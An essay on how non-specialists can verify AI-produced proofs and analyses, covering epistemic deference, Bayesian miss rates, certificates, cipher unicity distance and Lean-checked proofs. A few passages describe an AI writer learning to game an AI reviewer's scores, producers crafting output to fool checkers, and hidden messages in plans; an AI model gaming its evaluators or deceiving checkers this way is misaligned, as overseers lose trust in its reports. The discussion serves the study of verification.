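# Expert judgement and tool-assisted synthesis: verifying work one could not have produced

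## Relying on work you could not have done

Verifying work one could not have produced means deciding whether to accept a proof, an analysis or a piece of research without the skills needed to produce it. Patients have long had to do this with the opinions of doctors, and judges with those of expert witnesses. Scientists now have to do it more often, because AI systems produce proofs and analyses that draw on several disciplines, and the people who receive them are often specialists in only one of those disciplines or in none. Philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and psychologists have each studied part of the question of whether and how such people can tell if the work is correct.

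Suppose a coastal ecologist has twelve years of seagrass surveys and asks an AI system why the meadows died back in some bays and not in others. The system combines her surveys with a model of sediment chemistry and a method economists use to separate causes from coincidences. It returns a forty-page analysis, concluding that a change in the dredging rules caused the dieback. The prose is clear and the graphs look right, and she must decide whether to publish. She would immediately notice an impossible growth rate for seagrass, but not a wrong constant in the chemistry or a statistical assumption that her bays violate.

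The AI system is the producer of the work, and the ecologist is its checker, the person who must decide whether to accept it. The analysis is cross-field work, meaning that its conclusion rests on claims or methods from two or more disciplines. The ecologist is a non-specialist here, however good she is at ecology, because she lacks working competence in at least one of those disciplines.

### A dependence older than AI

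Most scientists would recognise her position. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, discussed a particle-physics article with 99 authors that reported measurements on 47 events involving charmed particles. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. Some fifty physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data, and the team split into five regional groups to analyse it. Hardwig observed that many of the 99 would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the apparatus. The example is extreme, but Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes ordinary laboratory science in much the same way, with one co-author typically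 unable to replicate what another has done.

Hardwig considered a case in which person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe some claim. B has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence and perhaps cannot even follow it. Hardwig held that B's belief in the claim can still be rational. Otherwise, he argued, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because no one person could gather all the evidence that bore on their beliefs. He also said that a layman who insists on thinking for himself about everything will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who defers. He allowed exceptions where the layman has grounds to suspect the expert's honesty or interests, and he granted that a layman has no good method when the best experts disagree.

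On Hardwig's account, a chain of deference may be long, but it is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. The physics collaboration met this condition because a physicist or technician could explain each number. The ecologist has nobody to ask about the chemistry in the forty pages on seagrass except the system that wrote them.

Under *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the authorship guidance of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), an author should be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for which other parts of the work. The guidance also bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for accuracy or integrity, and it holds humans responsible for whatever a chatbot contributed. An ecologist who published alone in a journal with these rules would therefore be responsible for the chemistry and the economics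 herself.

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, thinks the missing colleague matters a great deal. On the view she describes, scientists manage their dependence on work they cannot double-check by trusting people. Trust in this sense differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Scientists can accept instruments that most users do not understand, as long as some trustworthy person understands them and takes responsibility for them. No such person exists for an AI system whose workings nobody can follow. Ortmann replied in *Of opaque oracles* that scientists can reasonably depend on AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because trustworthy researchers have tested it and established its reliability. He argued that nobody needs to understand everything it learned in training.

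Ortmann seems to have the stronger argument in principle. But his reply works so well for AlphaFold2 because the program repeatedly gives one kind of answer, which researchers can compare with structures that others have measured. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI system that combines sediment chemistry with econometrics to explain dead seagrass, and a good record in each field would not show how often the system makes mistakes in combining them. So the gap Koskinen points to remains for one-off cross-field work, even if testing fills it rather than trust.

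AI has also changed the amount of work that needs checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad release of new results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed to the model. Some 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Somebody has to read the proofs of the rest. Within four days, three proofs had been withdrawn and fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at the frontier.

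The effect also appears in ordinary papers, where it changes what good writing indicates. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. Authors whose abstracts began to show traces of a language model went on to post about 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% more on the social science server SSRN than the comparison with similar authors would predict. More complex prose went with a better chance of peer-reviewed publication among papers written without a language model, but tended to go with a worse chance among papers written with one. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Publication is a rough measure of quality, the method for detecting AI use is imperfect, and the data predate reasoning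 models. Still, polished, intricate writing had been a weak sign of care, and readers who relied on it were misled when the paper was AI-assisted.

Human experts also show signs of being out of their depth, such as hesitation and self-doubt. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, observes that AI systems lack these signs. That fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which readily hedges and gives reasons for any step on request. But the ecologist can tell whether a chatbot's hedges fall where the errors are only in her own field, and not in chemistry, where the confident and doubtful passages are written in the same competent style.

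### Correct, known, understood

The seagrass analysis raises three separate questions: whether it is correct, whether the ecologist knows that it is correct, and whether she understands why. If the dredging rules really did kill the meadows, the analysis is correct whatever she thinks of it. If she publishes it because she liked the graphs, her belief is true by luck and is not knowledge. If two independent groups then rerun the analysis on other coasts and get the same result, she may come to know that it holds while understanding the chemistry no better than before.

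In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) call a finding verified once someone has checked it by methods that the scientific community accepts, such as replication or formal proof, and understood once members of that community can also explain, defend and contest it. Treatments can be verified without being fully understood. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. In mathematics, Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer search through more cases than any person could survey, and some mathematicians asked whether the two had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. Mathematicians accepted the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program that did the search. An AI may write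 a proof whose strategy no person has grasped.

Hardwig left readers to choose between two views of knowledge in large collaborations. Either a person can know something vicariously, without holding the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding the claim, or only the community knows it. Heidari and Mohseni accept dependence on other people because some member of the community understands the work and will answer questions about it, which fits the second view. If an AI system produced the result and no human has understood it, the community has no such member. Heidari and Mohseni would still let people use the result, provided that the paper states whether any human can explain why it holds and that later work depending on it discloses this too.

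Whether the ecologist needs to understand the chemistry depends on what she wants to do next. Knowing that the result is correct may be enough to decide whether it is fit to publish. But somebody has to understand it to notice that it fails in colder water or that a new kind of dredger has made it obsolete. Heidari and Mohseni make this point about science as a whole, arguing that a society that acts on findings it cannot explain is badly placed to recognise its own mistakes. Feeling that one understands a result does not show that it is correct, because a clear explanation of a false result can produce the same feeling, and the reader may then stop checking.

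### Evidence about the work, evidence about its source

A checker can come to accept a result by examining the work or its source. Levy describes a similar choice for a layman faced with experts who disagree, who can assess the issue himself or assess the experts' reliability. Levy finds the first option extremely unpromising, since it would take much of the expertise the layman lacks. Like most philosophers since Alvin Goldman, who proposed tests such as an expert's track record, he concentrates on the source, although he doubts that laymen can apply such tests well when it matters. He concedes in a footnote that judging between rival answers may take less expertise than finding an answer from scratch. This concession is important because the difference is enormous for some kinds of work.

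Hardwig insisted that evidence about a source is not evidence for the claim. He is right that the case for the claim gets no stronger when B learns that A has done the experiment, but B should still become more confident in it. For someone deciding whether to publish, that confidence is what counts, and it depends on both kinds of evidence.

Philosophers disagree about how to combine your own judgement with that of a more reliable source. Preemptionists hold that a source that reliably outperforms you should replace your judgement entirely, since mixing in your inferior opinion can only make the answer worse. Lange argues against applying this view to AI. He holds that a reliable system's output should count heavily, but as one reason among others, and that a user should withhold or revisit deference if the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, if the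 system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user knows something that the system plausibly did not consider. The last condition may well apply to the ecologist, who perhaps remembers that volunteers surveyed two of the bays in a stormy year and missed half the meadow. She has no such knowledge of the sediment chemistry, and there the preemptionist's advice is hard to fault if the system's record is as good as he assumes, though that is a large assumption for work this new.

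### What a passed check is worth

Whatever form a check takes, a colleague's reading or a computer's, it can go wrong in two ways. It can let a wrong result through, and the share of wrong results that it lets through is its miss rate, written $m$ below. It can also turn away a correct result, and the share of correct results that it turns away is its false-alarm rate, $f$. If $p$ is the probability that the result was right before anyone checked it, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right once it has passed:

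$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)\,m}$$

Evidence about the source mostly goes into $p$. Examining the work supplies the rest.

Suppose a producer's results are right 80% of the time, and a reader accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 results, the reader accepts 720 of the 800 right ones and 120 of the 200 wrong ones. An accepted result is therefore right in 720 cases out of 840, or about 86%, which is six points higher than before the check. If the reader accepted only 1% of the wrong results and everything else stayed the same, 2 wrong results would pass instead of 120, and an accepted result would be right about 99.7% of the time.

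| Check on 1,000 results, 800 of them right | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Chance that an accepted result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of right and 90% of wrong | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| Accepts 90% of right and 60% of wrong | 720 | 120 | about 86% |
| Accepts 90% of right and 1% of wrong | 720 | 2 | about 99.7% |
| Accepts 50% of right and 1% of wrong | 400 | 2 | about 99.5% |

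The arithmetic is easier to remember as odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a result is right by $(1-f)/m$. For the lenient reader the multiplier is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so odds of 4 to 1 become 6 to 1. For the strict check it is 90. A check that accepts right and wrong results equally often has a multiplier of 1, so a pass from it is no evidence that the result is right, however thorough the reading felt. The check in the last line of the table rejects half of all correct results, yet a pass from it justifies nearly as much confidence as a pass from the check above it. False alarms discard good work and force someone to redo it, but they barely reduce confidence in the results that pass.

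*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, says that the trustworthiness of a discovery depends on the strength of the independent check on it. The formula supports this, but the starting odds matter too. If the producer is right only half the time, a pass from the lenient reader raises confidence to no more than 60%, while a pass on the strict check still raises it to about 99%.

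Independence also matters. If a second lenient reader's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, a second pass multiplies the odds by another 1.5 and raises confidence to 90%. If the same smooth paragraph fools both, the second pass adds nothing. For the ecologist, three colleagues from her own department may add little more assurance than one, since none of them knows any sediment chemistry either.

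A check's miss rate also depends on the kind of error. To measure it, someone has to run the check on results independently known to be wrong and count how many pass. A referee who catches nine in ten of graduate students' mistakes may catch far fewer of an AI system's if those occur where students seldom go wrong or are presented in better prose.

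## When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Most people factoring 8051 with pencil and paper would try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and would fail 22 times before 83 worked. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, would take them one multiplication.

The two factors are a certificate for the claim that 8051 is not prime. A certificate is extra information, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer quick to check. Multiplying the factors has a miss rate of practically zero, since no wrong pair gives 8051 and only an arithmetic slip could let one through. The producer's record therefore does not matter, and even if an AI system got 999 of 1,000 factorisations wrong, the one that passed the check would still be right. The checker also does not need to know how to find factors or how the producer found them.

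Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions partly by whether they have such certificates. A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in reasonable time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Suppose a school wants to know whether it can fit its exams into ten sessions without giving any pupil two exams at once. If it can, a working timetable is the certificate, and a clerk can confirm it by checking each pupil's exams for clashes.

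If no timetable works, the school may have no comparably easy way to prove it. A pupil with eleven exams would be proof enough, but the obstacle may instead be how thousands of choices interact. Checking every possible timetable would then take far too long, and nobody knows a shorter proof that works in every case. One example proves that a solution exists, whereas a proof that none exists must rule out every candidate. Some claims of this kind do have short certificates. Mathematicians have shown that every prime number has one, even though being prime means having no factors other than 1 and the number itself. Most computer scientists expect that timetabling and many similar problems don't have short certificates of impossibility in every case. Nobody has proved this, or the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP, which says that some questions with quickly checkable answers have no quick method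 of solution.

### A record anyone can check

A good example comes from number theory in 2026. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and mathematicians study its rational points, the solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers or fractions. Two rational points on the curve $y^2 = x^3 + 17$ are (−2, 3) and (−1, 4). The line through them meets the curve again at (4, 9), and 9² equals 4³ + 17. By drawing more lines and reflecting the points they hit, one can reach every rational point on the curve from the original two. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points it needs, so this curve has rank 2. The point (4, 9) does not count as a third because it comes from the other two.

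Curves of high rank are rare. One catalogue lists hundreds of thousands of curves of rank 2 but only 19 of rank 5, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026 an anonymous account posted a curve of rank at least 30 and then one of rank at least 31. The account belonged to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Ava Howell. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that they used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude and a fairly simple prompt. By November, searchers had checked roughly 10¹⁹ curves, largely with AI's help, and had found three of rank at least 32. All the new curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006.

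The mathematician Andrej Dujella has put one of the three online, on a page titled *Rank ≥ 32*. The page has an equation, whose last constant has 106 digits, and a list of 32 points. Anyone with a computer can substitute each point into the equation and check whether the two sides are equal. The points must also be independent, or the list could be padded with points like (4, 9). To test this, standard software calculates a 32-by-32 table of numbers from the points and then its determinant, a single number that is zero if the points are not independent. A non-specialist has to trust the software and the theorem behind the determinant test, but mathematicians established both long before anyone found this curve.

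The checker can ignore the 10¹⁹ curves and Elkies's technique. The account in August was anonymous and had no record to judge, but this did not matter because the curves came with their points.

The 32 points show only that the rank is at least 32. Proving that it is exactly 32 would require ruling out another independent point among infinitely many rational points, and failing to find one is not proof. Methods for bounding a rank from above exist, but the calculations are very difficult on curves this large. The proof that Elkies's 2006 curve has rank exactly 28 assumed an unproved generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis.

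Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. A new record would refute a proposed limit of 32, but no number of records could prove that there is no limit. Blair Butler, one of the people who found a rank-32 curve, told Quanta Magazine that settling this seemed to need "some kind of genuine new idea". Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected a new record every week after August, as an advertisement for some unpublished general method. By mid-November the record had risen only once more, from 31 to 32.

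### Confirming a cipher one could not break

A cipher also has a certificate, though a less perfect one. In the autumn of 2026 Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry reproduction of a coded letter sent in 1809 to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code, tasks normally done by different specialists (The News International, *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, 2026). The letter's two dozen lines gave the positions of French and allied troops. Church needed to know "very little" about codebreaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

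Someone like Church can often tell whether such a reading is right by applying the proposed key to the marks and seeing whether sensible text comes out. But if the message is short, a wrong key can also produce sensible text. For example, a cipher might shift each letter along the alphabet by an amount set by a five-letter key. If the message is WNAIW, one key turns it into RIVER and another into WATER. Every five-letter word has a key that produces it, so a sensible result is no evidence that the key is right.

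In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much text it takes to exclude such accidents. He called the amount the unicity distance. In a simple substitution cipher each letter of the alphabet stands for another, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, or 2 multiplied by itself 88.4 times. Picking out one key therefore takes 88.4 bits of information. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every position, each letter of a message would carry 4.7 bits. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.5. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of the language, and it means that each extra letter of text cuts the number of wrong keys that still give sensible English by a factor of about nine. The wrong keys run out at roughly

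$$\frac{88.4 \text{ bits}}{3.2 \text{ bits per letter}} \approx 28 \text{ letters.}$$

With 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key gives sensible English is about one in a trillion. At that length, a person who could never have found the key can be confident in it, as long as they can read English.

Codes with more possible keys need more text. If a clerk used 100 symbols that could each stand for any of the 26 letters, the key would take about 470 bits and the unicity distance would rise to about 147 letters. Many historical codes also had numbers for whole words and names. If a number for a town occurs only once, the town may remain a guess even when the rest of the message is certain. When the key is random and as long as the message, no amount of text is enough.

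Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had solved most of them since mid-September. He expected some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data on them. He was talking about solving them, but a shortage of text would also make a proposed solution harder to confirm.

Church sensibly asked Tomokiyo to verify his reading. When one model both transcribes the marks and decodes them, it may read a smudge as whatever symbol fits its solution. A checker who starts from the model's transcription will not notice the error. Comparing the transcription with the scan requires patience but little knowledge of cryptography.

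Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist, ended a 1653 book containing 32 short petitions with two lines of 32 numbers each. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, described giving the puzzle to an Anthropic model, which solved it in 44 minutes. The model found that the first number in a line gives the position of a word in the first petition, the second number a word in the second petition, and so on, and that the first letters of these words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. Anyone who can count words can check this solution. It is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since 64 letters of English contain about 205 bits of redundancy, and trying a billion rules would have used up only 30 of them.

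The counting does not show that Urquhart's cipher was in the original book. Readers raised the question in the comments on a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026). On a Czech technology site, the contributor kjfriedo reported in *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém* that the rule yields all 64 letters in an 1834 edition. The British Library's copy from 1653 lacks the cipher, while one in the National Library of Scotland has it in full. Historians of printing would need to examine the copies to explain how they came to differ.

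The same model also proposed a reading of a longer cipher by Urquhart, with 285 numbers. Nine letters in a row make no sense, every number from the 159th onwards needs a shift of one page, and 44 of the 275 readable letters come from a word one to three places away from the one the rule specifies. kjfriedo thinks this solution is less firmly verified than the first, and every adjustment does make it easier to get a sensible text by luck. But 275 letters have about 880 bits of redundancy, and choosing which 44 to adjust, and by how much, uses up roughly 300. The reading of the poem as a whole therefore looks right, but the nine letters and the explanation for the shift remain doubtful.

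### Which tasks are like this

For curves and ciphers, checking is unusually easy compared with producing. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compared them with less favourable tasks. A finished sudoku takes moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as doing the addition. Some claims take far longer to check than to make, such as the claim that a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people, which would take years to test.

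Wei gives five conditions for easy verification:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- one can check many solutions at the same time;
- the result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions from better to worse, rather than just pass or fail them.

Wei drew up the list with training in mind. If developers can score a task automatically, they can have an AI system practise it millions of times, and Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. For a person with a single result to judge, it hardly matters whether a check can handle thousands of solutions or rank them. The ecologist with her forty pages on seagrass doesn't need a fast check either, and would happily spend a month on one. She needs agreement on what would count as correct and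 a check that seldom errs. She also needs to be able to carry out the check herself, a requirement that is not on Wei's list. Noticing that her bays violate a statistical assumption takes a good deal of expertise, unlike checking a sudoku.

If Wei is right, AI systems will tend to be least reliable on the work that is hardest to check. Discussing the Urquhart cipher, Schneier similarly observed that AI is good at things that involve "lots of searching and testing". This pattern is a problem for a checker, because she depends more on the producer's reliability when her check is weak. Wei notes, however, that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, for example by writing thorough test cases before anyone writes the program. The ecologist could hold back the surveys from three bays and see whether the system's analysis predicts them.

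### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people have generalised too freely from problems like factoring. NP is defined as a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so he says the usual lesson amounts to claiming that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. This is trivial, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A commenter offered a simpler example. Multiplying two primes to get a number like 8051 takes one step, but someone given only 8051 must search for the primes to confirm that it is the product of two.

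The successes with ciphers partly support his view. Jaff had told the model to avoid puzzles that could support many plausible answers, so the one it solved was likely to be easy to check.

Several people who replied thought the counterexamples proved less than they seemed to. One pointed out that in the theory of NP, to verify means to check a proof that somebody has supplied. If someone sends a program without a proof that it stops, the checker can send it back. It is easy to check that a number is the product of two primes if the producer includes the primes. Another applied the same reasoning to borderline cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches high and get one of 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler.

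The response from Wentworth's side was that this works badly against an adversary. A check has to cope with every input it might meet, and a producer who wants to fool the checker will search for the input that does. She will not send that one back, because nothing about it looks wrong. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. (Nor, came the retort, would anyone feel competent to write.)

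A producer can mislead a checker without intending to. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes how this can happen when developers train or select an AI writer using an AI reviewer's scores. If the reviewer favours confident phrasing or a familiar layout, the writer learns to supply them, and its scores rise without its work becoming more accurate.

The most hopeful reply was that flaws are much easier to confirm than to find. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but once somebody points one out, others can usually confirm it, if necessary by attacking the program. This helps, and much of the case for AI critics rests on it. But as another commenter objected, confirming individual flaws never establishes that none are left. "This plan contains no hidden message" is a claim about every place a message could hide, so it is more like "no timetable exists" than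 "here is a timetable".

I think Wentworth is right that checking has no general advantage over producing, and his critics are right that a checker can often refuse work that comes without a certificate. Doing so means rejecting some sound work, but this barely reduces confidence in the work that passes. Refusal is a good policy for curves, ciphers and many programs, but it depends on a certificate being possible.

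### A ladder of checks

Most research must rely on weaker checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* sorts the checks available to AI systems that do research into eight tiers, based on whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is for the system to pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | Example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a formal proof | Theorem proving | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
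| II | A program passes tests, or a formula predicts data kept back for the purpose | Coding | Untested cases, and right answers for wrong reasons |
| III | A physical experiment or a simulation agrees | Automated laboratories | Why it happened, and whether it holds under other conditions |
| IV | The cited sources exist and support the statements | Literature synthesis | Whether the conclusion follows from the sources |
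| V | A learned score or other proxy is high | Automated research loops | Whether the score goes with correctness |
| VI | A human expert approves | Work shared between people and AI | Whatever the expert overlooks |
| VII | AI agents agree, or their logs look in order | Teams of AI agents | Errors the agents share |
| VIII | A model approves, often the one that did the work | AI judges | Nearly everything |

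The ends of the ladder are hard to dispute. The middle is less convincing because the survey ranks checks by independence, not by measured miss rates. An expert in sediment chemistry might well catch more mistakes in the seagrass analysis than a learned score would, although the expert is a tier lower. The ladder also doesn't account for how well someone carries out a check, such as whether a program passed thorough tests or only three weak ones.

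The gap between tiers III and IV matters most for synthesis. An experiment tests the claim itself, while looking up a citation tests only where the claim came from. In the survey's example, a chest X-ray report can point to a real opacity in the image and still give the wrong diagnosis. A literature review can likewise classify every study correctly as for or against a hypothesis and still reach a false conclusion, because unfavourable studies were never published or because an unmeasured factor influenced all the studies.

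Even an experiment supports less than people tend to read into it. When an automated laboratory makes a film and measures its conductivity, the measurement establishes the conductivity of that sample, but not the general relation between structure and conductivity that led the system to try the film. If a language model then explains why the film conducts so well, the laboratory does not test that explanation.

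A single piece of work can therefore fall on several tiers, and the survey warns that its best-supported claim may make the others seem more credible. In the seagrass analysis, the ecologist could rerun the code and confirm that the data give the numbers in the graphs. She could look up the papers cited for the chemical constants, and a laboratory could measure sulphide in mud from her bays. None of these checks tests the conclusion that the dredging rules caused the dieback, which depends on putting the parts together. That conclusion falls on the fourth tier at best, and mostly on the sixth, and no one expert covers all three fields.

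The ecologist cannot solve this by asking the system for a certificate, because no file could contain the observations needed. The claim about the dredging rules depends on what would have happened to the same meadows under the old rules, which nobody observed. A broader claim, such as that seagrass dies back wherever sulphide in the mud exceeds a certain level, covers unsurveyed bays and future summers. Mathematicians face a similar problem when they ask whether ranks have a limit, but a proof can cover infinitely many curves because everything about them follows from their definitions, which is not true of bays. One healthy meadow growing in high-sulphide mud would count against the broader claim, and the ecologist could go and look at it, though somebody would still have to confirm that the mud sample came from the right bay.

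## Proofs checked by computer

A proof can settle a claim about infinitely many cases, but someone still has to check it. Mathematicians write ordinary proofs for other experts and leave out whatever an expert can fill in, so a non-specialist can rarely check one. Experts also check less than outsiders suppose. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own major papers years after it was published. The error had survived because readers rarely go through the hard technical arguments of an author they trust. Voevodsky concluded that only computers could guarantee correctness on a large scale.

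A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013, is the one most often in the news. Its users have built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

### How a proof assistant works

About a hundred years ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each entry is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, some statement A and the statement that A implies the new one. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in this form, which makes even simple arguments very long. But checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can do it.

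Lean's rules differ from Hilbert's, but the idea is similar. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user first writes a formal statement: for all whole numbers m and n, if m = 2a for some a and n = 2b for some b, then m + n = 2c for some c. The proof then has to give a + b as the value of c and derive 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) from rules already in the system. A part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step of the finished proof follows. The kernel would reject a proof that gave a × b instead.

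Most of Lean lies outside the kernel. People and AI systems write proofs with commands that search for missing steps. These commands can be complicated and full of mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. In his talk *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) described the kernel as small and noted that users can export a proof and check it with other programs.

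A formal proof is therefore a certificate, like the 32 points on the elliptic curve, and people can accept it without anyone having read it. Unlike the points, it can also show that something does not exist. Thomas Hales needed this for his 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. Fukui recounts that after years of work, the referees reported that they were "99% certain" and could not check all the computations. Hales and his collaborators finished a formal proof in 2014.

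Until recently, most results took too much work to formalise. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, cites an old rule of thumb that a page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours to formalise. Supposing that a page of research takes 20 times as long, he estimates that formalising one 166-page OpenAI paper would take 132,800 hours of human work, but OpenAI did it in 17 hours.

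### Four questions to ask

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), written by engineers, warns that the kernel checks proofs and not statements. This is one reason "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives four questions to ask about a Lean-checked proof, especially one written by AI.

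**The formal statement may not match the informal one.** Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version for all natural numbers a, b and c. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and it compiles.

That mistake would be noticed quickly, since nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of $\sqrt{ab} \le (a+b)/2$, which holds for all non-negative a and b. If an AI system adds the condition that both are at least 1, the statement is still true and the kernel will accept a proof of it, but it no longer covers a = ½.

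Someone other than the producer has to check that all of the code compiles in Lean without errors. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox in case it deleted his files, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

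A changed definition in a large library might make a familiar-looking statement trivial. To rule this out, someone writes the intended statement in a short separate file that uses only trusted definitions, and a comparison program confirms that the library proves the same statement. Checkers also list the axioms the theorem depends on, because Lean lets authors mark a step as unfinished or assume what they cannot prove.

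The proof checker's kernel might have a bug that lets an invalid proof through. The remedy is to export the proof and run it through other checkers, preferably written by different people in different programming languages.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the anonymous elliptic curves, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper.

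Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, observes that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. A referee judging by that record would have given this one poor odds, but those odds hardly matter if the check is strict enough. Suppose only one such claim in ten thousand is right, and only one false proof in a billion would pass every check. If a claim passes, the odds that it is right are then 100,000 to 1.

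*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, goes through Buzzard's four questions and certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct. The checks took about a day.

Alpöge had not written the statement himself. Mathlib already had one, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In ordinary notation it says that for every complex number s,

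$$\zeta(s) = 0,\ \ s \ne -2(n+1) \text{ for every natural number } n,\ \ s \ne 1 \ \ \Rightarrow\ \ \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A reader who has just seen the Fermat example can work out why the statement says n + 1 and not n. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and the list of known zeros starts at −2. The reason for the condition s ≠ 1 is harder to work out. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Lean's version has a value there that nobody chose. According to Fukui, Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early formulation depended on this value. If it had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point anyway.

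Dozens of people compiled the code, including Andrew Sutherland of MIT. His log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Two comparison programs confirmed that the theorem was stated exactly as in Mathlib. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers then checked the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound. The export contains no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with these checks.

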